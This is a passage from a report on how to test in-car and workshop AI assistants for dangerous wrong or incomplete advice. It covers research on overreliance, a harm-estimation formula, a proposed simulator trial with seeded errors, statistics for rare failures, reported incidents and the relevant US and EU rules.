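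People are unlikely to notice on their own that an answer leaves something out. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could use a plan that GPT-4 had written. The researchers had removed a key step from every GPT-4 plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Receiving advice also made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. A missing warning in a repair procedure could go unnoticed in the same way, since a long and detailed answer gives little sign that anything is missing.

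### Disclaimers and highlighted words

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the assistant may be wrong. Google does this on its help page for Gemini in cars. Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with two other methods in an experiment with 400 people.

Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. The first group got the advice alone. The second also saw a reminder to verify it. The third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had been less certain to choose. The fourth got advice that only implied an answer, so they had to work it out.

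These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the person and the model disagreed at first.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

The figures for wrong advice include people who swapped one wrong answer for another, so they are not comparable with those of Jones and colleagues.

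People shown highlighting or implied answers followed wrong advice significantly less often. They also followed right advice less often, although that difference could be due to chance. The disclaimer appeared to do best because it reduced overreliance without making people reject good advice. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the share who followed right advice by the share who followed wrong advice. The ratio was 1.17 with advice alone and 1.62 with the disclaimer, a statistically significant difference.

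That success could easily be luck, because it was the only significant improvement in this ratio among 12 comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. Participants also had to answer without consulting outside sources, so they could not do what the disclaimer recommended, and if the disclaimer helped, it did so by making them think again.

The jar questions were the clearest case of people becoming sceptical of all advice, good or bad. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people may have skipped the calculation because it was too much trouble, and a driver would have even more reason to skip it.

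Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On the logic questions, it rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they made the correct choice.

Other research also gives little support to general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. They also cite a study in which people became more sceptical of AI in general but were no less influenced by particular false claims it had made. A driver who reacted this way might ignore good advice about her tyres and still believe a bad answer about her brakes.

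### Sources, doubts and reasons to disagree

Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the assistant cites its sources, probably because sources make checking easier. An explanation without a source can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. It can make an answer feel complete without giving them a new way to check it. They report the direction of these effects but not their size.

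Evidence is mixed on whether an AI helps users by expressing doubt. Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. But Blanchard and colleagues cite a result in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. An assistant that sounds equally doubtful about everything does not help a driver choose which answers to check.

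Another option is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment covering three kinds of task, in which describing an AI's typical failures helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. An assistant could tell a driver, for example, "I can't read your brake-fluid level", which is short and points to something she can check once she has stopped.

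Srinivasan and Thomason tested counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI's own answer might be wrong. For example, an AI might give bronchitis as the likely diagnosis and then mention a symptom that fits something else. They showed counter-explanations only when a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10. When it was below 5, they showed reasons in favour of the AI's answer.

In one of their experiments, 60 people answered science questions with help from a small language model, and half of them also saw these explanations. With the explanations, the share of wrong advice accepted by people with high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and the share of right advice rejected by people with low trust fell from 65% to 44%. Accuracy when trust was high or low rose from 58% to 68%. Unlike several methods that Bo and colleagues tested, the explanations did not make people more sceptical of everything.

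Timing seemed to matter. Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared with every answer, and in one test people with high trust did worse with them than with no explanation. Showing supporting reasons every time made doctors' decisions less accurate. People may stop reading a message that always appears.

When trust was high, the researchers also improved participants' decisions by making them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. A pause seems to help when it gives people time to consider the advice after they see it.

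This system would be impractical in a car as it stands, because participants had to rate their trust after every question. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions instead, but none of their methods identified moments of high or low trust well, and the best F1 score was 0.5. A simpler rule would be to give counter-explanations whenever a wrong answer could be dangerous, whatever the driver's level of trust. This would keep them out of low-risk conversations, such as those about restaurants.

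### What changes in a moving car or beside a running machine

The people in these experiments sat at a screen, and their only task was to decide whether to accept the advice. Speech, time pressure and divided attention could each change how well drivers and technicians check an answer.

Some of the remedies don't work in speech. Highlighted words have no obvious spoken equivalent. A driver who hears that an answer comes from page 212 of the manual can't look at the page, so the citation doesn't make checking easier, and it might even make a wrong answer more convincing. The assistant can speak a disclaimer, but that lengthens the reply. Counter-explanations would adapt best to speech, if a developer can reduce each one to a short sentence.

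Time pressure limits checking, but its overall effect on reliance is harder to predict. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weighed the mental effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and relied less on wrong advice when the benefit was large. A driver with a brake warning has a lot to gain from checking the assistant's answer. But at 110 km/h, she would travel about 460 metres in the 15 seconds that Srinivasan and Thomason gave people to read a supporting explanation.

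Divided attention probably makes people worse at checking answers. To notice that an answer is incomplete, a driver has to remember it, compare it with what she can see, and think of what it leaves out, all of which adds to her cognitive load. The Maryland drivers missed more signals when they talked to Gemini, even though nobody had asked them to judge its answers. The link between effortful thinking and resistance to persuasion also suggests that distraction weakens checking, but that evidence comes from differences between people, not from experiments that gave participants a second task.

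Being able to see, hear and feel the machine could also protect drivers and technicians, whereas a participant with a physics question has only the text. For example, a soft brake pedal is strong evidence against an assistant's claim that the brakes are fine. This protection is weakest when the danger is hidden, as with air trapped in a cylinder.

The percentages from screen experiments therefore can't be used as estimates for the road or the workshop, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. Another reason for caution is that 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used participants without relevant expertise.

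Some of the findings should still apply to driving, because they don't depend on the screen. A driver who doesn't know what a light means has little to compare a wrong answer with, whether she reads it or hears it, and she can't learn from an error she never discovers. Driving is unlikely to make either problem smaller. The effects of disclaimers, citations and pauses are much less certain to apply, because people need time and attention to use them. Researchers could measure this directly by giving the same seeded errors to people at a desk and in a driving simulator.

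## Designing tests that predict real harm

Bad advice injures someone only if several steps go wrong in a row. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the expected harm per question:

harm per question = P(safety-relevant) × P(wrong if relevant) × P(acted on if wrong) × P(injury if acted on)

As an invented example, suppose 1% of drivers' questions bear on safety, the assistant gets 5% of those wrong, drivers act on half of the wrong answers, and 1% of those actions injure someone. The expected injury rate is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 2.5 injuries per million questions. A carmaker whose customers asked 100 million questions a year would expect 250 injuries.

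An answer that omits a warning counts as wrong here. The formula leaves out distraction, which has to be added separately.

### Which test measures which factor

| Factor | Invented value | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(safety-relevant) | 1% | Logs of real questions | One small sample from a simulator |
| P(wrong if relevant) | 5% | Comparing answers with the manual | Many tests, often with questions chosen to cause failures |
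| P(acted on if wrong) | 50% | Trials with seeded errors | Experiments with people at a screen |
| P(injury if acted on) | 1% | Accident records and engineering analysis | No direct measurements |

Distraction tests measure none of these factors, and answer tests measure only the second. No test of an assistant measures the last, but engineers could estimate it from other evidence, for example by working out how often a car with low brake fluid loses its brakes before the driver notices.

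Multiplying uncertain numbers compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four values could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to about 200 injuries per million questions. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which factor to measure next than for predicting accidents.

Averages from separate tests can also mislead. Suppose half the safety-relevant questions are about tyres and half about brakes. The assistant gets 9% of the tyre questions and 1% of the brake questions wrong, and acting on a wrong answer causes an injury 0.1% of the time for tyres and 1.9% of the time for brakes. The averages are still 5% and 1%, but there are only 0.7 injuries per million questions. If the error rates were swapped, there would be 4.3. Testers need to report errors by topic to detect this difference.

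Improving one factor can make another worse. If a developer cuts the error rate from 5% to 3%, but drivers then trust the assistant enough to act on 90% of its wrong answers, harm rises slightly, to 2.7 injuries per million.

### Why good scores may not carry over to users

A high score on answer tests doesn't guarantee that users will do well, as the medical experiment mentioned earlier showed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked them to imagine they had it. Each person named the conditions it might be and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

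Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with language models playing patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
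|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models missed some conditions they could otherwise identify because people described their symptoms incompletely. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of these. Overall, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the whole scenario.

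People also did little to separate the models' right suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions people then listed in their own answers, 39% were right.

A driver who glances at a warning light for a second is likely to describe it incompletely. If testers give the assistant a full description, such as "a red exclamation mark in a circle with brackets, parking brake off", they are measuring how the assistant performs without a real driver's input.

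The models' exam scores didn't predict how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios people were given. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

Simulated patients' scores for choosing an action only weakly predicted real people's scores, and their scores for naming conditions didn't predict them at all. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. CAR-bench and several of BMW's tests rely on simulated drivers, and nobody appears to have checked whether the simulated drivers' results match those of real drivers.

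The gap between the models' scores and their users' results probably won't be the same size in cars. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, which are now far behind the best, with participants who were not ill. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would help real users more or just widen the gap. A carmaker can only find out by testing its assistant with people.

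### A trial with seeded errors

Researchers can safely measure the third factor, how often people act on wrong advice, in a driving simulator. In one possible trial, a computer would randomly assign 400 drivers to four groups of 100. Two groups would get correct advice about a red brake light, and two would get advice with a deliberate error. In each pair, one group would drive in light traffic and the other in heavy traffic, where cognitive load is higher.

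Each driver would first use the assistant for 20 minutes for directions, music and questions about harmless lights. All of these answers would be right, because people who have seen an assistant do well may be more likely to accept its first error. The red light would then come on, and the driver would ask about it in her own words. A hidden operator would play one of two recorded replies:

- Correct: "That light means the parking brake is on or the brake fluid is low. Release the parking brake. If the light stays on, stop as soon as it is safe."
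- Seeded error: "That light means the parking brake is on or the brake fluid is low. Release the parking brake. The switch is on the centre console, just behind the gear selector."

Both replies are 30 words long and differ only in the last sentence. If the reply without the warning were shorter, researchers couldn't tell whether the missing warning or the shorter conversation had changed what drivers did.

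The light would stay on after the driver released the parking brake, and the road would pass two places where she could safely stop. Driving past both would count as the unsafe act. The researchers would set this definition before the first session, and the simulator can record the act automatically. Some drivers would ask whether it was safe to carry on. In both groups, the assistant would answer that it had no more information. The researchers would report these drivers separately because they had noticed that something was missing.

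The same drive could measure distraction. Drivers would do the Detection Response Task (DRT) during some of the harmless conversations and during a few minutes of just driving. In another conversation, the car ahead would brake hard. The DRT would end before the red light came on because the task itself takes attention. Researchers would then have data from the same people on both distraction and responses to bad advice.

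### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who act unsafely in two groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of drivers drive on after correct advice and 25% do so after the seeded error, each group needs 97 drivers, or 100 by a slightly more exact formula. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require nearly 700 drivers per group.

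Testing whether heavy traffic makes the error more dangerous is harder, because it means comparing two differences. Suppose the error raises unsafe acts from 10% to 25% in light traffic and from 10% to 40% in heavy traffic. With 100 people per group, the trial would detect this extra effect only about half the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 210 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 850 in all.

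Each driver can face only one seeded error, because once she discovers it, she is likely to check everything else the assistant tells her. This makes the trial more expensive than a text test, in which the same assistant can answer thousands of questions.

The choice of drivers also affects how well a test predicts harm. In a planned track study of phone apps shown on a car's screen, NHTSA will exclude people who drive in glasses, take sedatives or have had more than two at-fault accidents in two years. These rules suit a study that uses eye tracking on a real track, but they leave out some of the people most likely to have an accident. A simulator trial could include more of them.

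Researchers could run a similar trial with technicians and a press that has a mechanically blocked ram and no power or compressed air. The faulty advice would omit the step of fitting the usual block, and researchers would count reaching under the ram without it as the unsafe act. Radio calls and alarms from a second machine would raise the workload. Technicians who know the press is disabled may skip precautions they would take on a working one, but this should also affect the group given correct advice.

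Nobody can die in a simulator, and some people drive differently there, so the difference between groups is more trustworthy than either percentage alone. If 25% drive on after the seeded error and 10% drive on after correct advice, the error accounts for only 15 percentage points, which is the figure to use in the harm formula. With the other invented values unchanged, the harm would be 0.75 injuries per million questions.

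### Consent and debriefing

A seeded-error trial deceives participants, at least by omission. If researchers announced that the assistant would give incomplete advice about the brakes, drivers would watch for it and the trial would measure very little. The consent form could say that the assistant may make mistakes, as Google already tells its users, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose afterwards. An ethics committee would have to decide whether this is enough.

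Bean and colleagues obtained such approval and limited the risk by using written scenarios. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed in the easier tests. For drivers, testing could start at a desk, then move to a simulator and finally a closed track. Tests that give drivers deliberately wrong advice about brakes should not take place on public roads.

The greatest risk may come after the trial, because a driver who leaves believing that a brake warning light is harmless could act on this in her own car. In the first part of its track study, NHTSA allows about five minutes for a debriefing, mostly to collect participants' opinions. Researchers who deliberately introduce an error would also have to correct it, explain what the light means and have the driver repeat the right response before she leaves. They should let her withdraw her data once she knows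 about the deception.

Some participants will be upset to learn that they made a dangerous mistake. Researchers can tell them how many others made the same mistake, and can design the test so that it doesn't lead to a staged crash. When testing technicians, researchers should also give the employer only group results, because a technician who fears for her job may be unusually careful or refuse to take part.

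### What to compare the assistant with

An assistant that sometimes gives dangerous advice may still be safer than what people would use without it. Suppose 15% of drivers with no help keep driving with a red warning light on, compared with 10% of those who get correct advice and 25% of those whose advice omits the warning to stop. If the assistant omits that warning 5% of the time, about 10.8% of its users will keep driving. The assistant would be safer than no help as long as it omitted the warning from fewer than a third of its answers.

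If only 8% of drivers who consult the paper manual drove on, the assistant would do worse than the manual even if it never made a mistake. The right baseline therefore depends on what people would do without the assistant. A driver at 110 km/h is unlikely to get the manual out of the glovebox, so comparing the assistant with no help is more realistic. A technician may well have the manual beside her, although some start work without reading all of it.

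Bean and colleagues let people in the control group use their normal sources rather than choosing a baseline for them. This made the test harder for the models, which might have looked useful if the control group had had no help at all.

Tests of distraction can usefully compare an assistant with touchscreens and phone calls, because drivers already use them. But drivers also ask an assistant things they would never have looked up otherwise, and these conversations should be compared with driving alone. Trials that give everyone the same tasks, on either an assistant or a touchscreen, can't detect these extra conversations. Researchers could count them by letting people use the assistant as they liked for several weeks.

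The planned track study will compare apps shown from a phone with carmakers' built-in systems. Earlier in the research, participants will wear goggles that block their view every 1.5 seconds. Before they receive any training, NHTSA will record their mistakes and how they recover. Recording mistakes before training would also be worth doing in a trial of assistants, because their users rarely receive any.

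### Showing that a failure is rare

If an assistant answers 100 questions about warnings without an omission, its true failure rate could still be 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains this to surgeons who report operations without complications. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, for n above 30.

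The rule comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. To show that an assistant fails less than once in 10,000 questions, a tester needs 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester asks about 300 warnings, wording each question in 100 different ways. If the wording never affects whether the assistant answers correctly, these 30,000 questions count as only 300 trials, and the limit is 1%.

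Using an LLM judge increases the number of tests needed. If the judge catches only 85% of omissions, showing that the omission rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 35,000 tests in which it finds none. The test questions must also resemble those that people ask, and evaluators must repeat the tests after a major update to the model.

Testers can use software to ask an assistant 30,000 questions, but a simulator study with 30,000 drivers is impractical and could not count real injuries. Showing directly that an assistant causes fewer than 2.5 injuries per million questions would take 1.2 million conversations without an injury, and someone would have to find out what happened after each one. Before release, testers can therefore only measure the earlier steps toward an injury and estimate the rest.

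### Complete warnings and short answers

In *Bilförarna blir galna* ("Drivers are going mad"), Karlsson (2026) reports complaints from drivers that Gemini in Android Auto talks too much. A developer who responds by shortening every answer may remove warnings.

A rough calculation suggests that a relevant warning is worth the time. Fifteen extra words take about six seconds to say, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 180 metres. US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per million kilometres. If listening raised the risk by 20%, the extra six seconds would cause about one additional crash per 25 million answers. In the imagined trial, leaving out the warning led an additional 15% of drivers to drive on. If 1% of those drivers were injured, there would be about one injury per 670 answers. Even if the 1% figure were a thousand times too high, the warning would prevent far more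 harm than it caused.

This holds only for warnings that apply to the question. A warning about brakes adds nothing to an answer about pairing a phone, and people may stop listening to an assistant that warns them about everything. They may also interrupt before they hear a warning that comes last.

When a warning light comes on, the assistant could first tell the driver what to do now, such as "Stop when it's safe", then explain the light, and leave the rest of the procedure until the car is parked. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having one group of drivers hear the instruction to stop first and another group hear it last. They should also measure distraction in the same drivers, because a sudden "Stop" might startle someone in heavy traffic or make her brake in a dangerous place.

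### Evidence after release

Once an assistant is on sale, its logs can provide data on real use that laboratory tests lack. The developer can use them to learn how many questions bear on safety and how drivers phrase them. The developer can also compare a random sample of the answers with the manual to get an error rate for real questions. Using the logs requires drivers' consent or careful removal of personal details, since people say private things in their cars.

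Carmakers could link the assistant's logs to data from the vehicle. If a driver asks about a red brake warning light, the car can record whether the light stayed on and how soon she stopped. The company could also randomly assign each customer to one of two safe versions of an answer, such as one with a warning at the start and one with it at the end, and compare how many stop. No published study of this kind appears to exist.

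Reports of near-misses are cheaper to collect. Pilots in the US can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and employers could set up a similar system for technicians who use assistants. But people can only report errors they notice, and evaluators can't calculate a rate from the reports without knowing how many people used the assistant.

Crash investigators need to know whether the driver had been talking to an assistant. A car's event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash, but not what an assistant told the driver ten minutes earlier. A useful record of the conversation would contain the question as the system transcribed it, the passages it retrieved, the answer, when the driver interrupted, and the model version.

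Systems that steer the car are easier to investigate than conversational assistants. NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software that people add to their cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Five crashes were enough to raise suspicion because they followed a visible pattern, but crashes after bad advice from an assistant could look like ordinary brake failures or driver error.

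### Has advice from a chatbot caused an accident?

A limited search found no verified road or machine accident that followed a chatbot's advice. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because few investigators would have checked for such advice.

The closest well-documented case involves hikers. In late August 2026, rescuers reached three hikers stranded on Mount Shasta in California. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Gemini, and the office said Gemini had advised them to take far too little food and water. One of them fell and injured his knee. But they had also reached the summit around seven hours after the recommended turnaround time and come down in the dark, so how much of the injury to blame on the advice is a matter of judgement.

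News coverage can also exaggerate a chatbot's role. In *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, Peterson (2026) describes how a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge in British Columbia. Stories that he had planned his trip with Claude spread widely, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and a hiking app.

Such cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many people use chatbots. At Grand Teton National Park, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. If a quarter of all hikers use AI, about a quarter of rescued hikers will have used it even if it has no effect on safety. Rescues also haven't clearly increased. Peterson reports that the Mount Shasta office expects about a dozen this year, which is average. Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls by October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025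 and 377 in 2024, though the 2026 figure leaves out more than two months.

There are more reports of medical harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, includes a patient who took sodium bromide for about three months, reportedly on ChatGPT's advice, and went to hospital with psychosis. Doctors published the case in a medical journal. Other cases rest on lawsuits that no court has decided:

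- CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a man who says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot reached his lungs.
- Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports a family's claim about a woman with epilepsy.

Medical cases may be easier to trace than driving cases because the conversations are usually typed and the harm can develop over weeks. A driver's spoken question may leave no record that her family or the police can find.

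Counts from incident databases vary widely. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had 12 matches and the OECD's monitor had 77. The OECD collects and classifies news stories automatically, so an entry may merely repeat an allegation. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), for example, has an AI-generated summary of a lawsuit. These databases can reveal new kinds of harm, but not how common harm is.

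### What regulators require

NHTSA has ordered US carmakers to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 assistance was in use. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The order doesn't cover conversational assistants, so it doesn't require carmakers to report a crash that follows an assistant's bad advice in a car without either system.

Consumer Reports points out two weaknesses in NHTSA's crash reporting rule, even for the systems the rule covers. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential, and they have to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Its cars were sending data to the company, but Ford hadn't designed the data system to report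 crashes. Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that can receive such data to identify and report incidents. The same requirement would matter a great deal for assistants, because their developers often process the conversations on their own servers.

NHTSA's limits on how long drivers glance at a device are voluntary and don't cover voice interfaces. OSHA's lockout standard, however, requires employers to have written procedures and training for work on hazardous machines, and an assistant's answer doesn't replace either.

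In Europe, new cars must have a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety but doesn't make law, has rewarded physical controls for basic functions such as indicators and wipers since 2026. These measures address visual and manual distraction but don't assess what an assistant says.

EU machinery law requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and supply instructions with the necessary warnings. A new regulation, due to replace the current directive in January 2027, explicitly covers software that performs a safety function. A chatbot that only explains the manual probably doesn't perform one, especially if a technician opens it on her own phone.

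The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including some safety components of products, but cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. None of these US or European rules appears to require a company to measure how often its assistant omits a warning, or how often people act on the answer.
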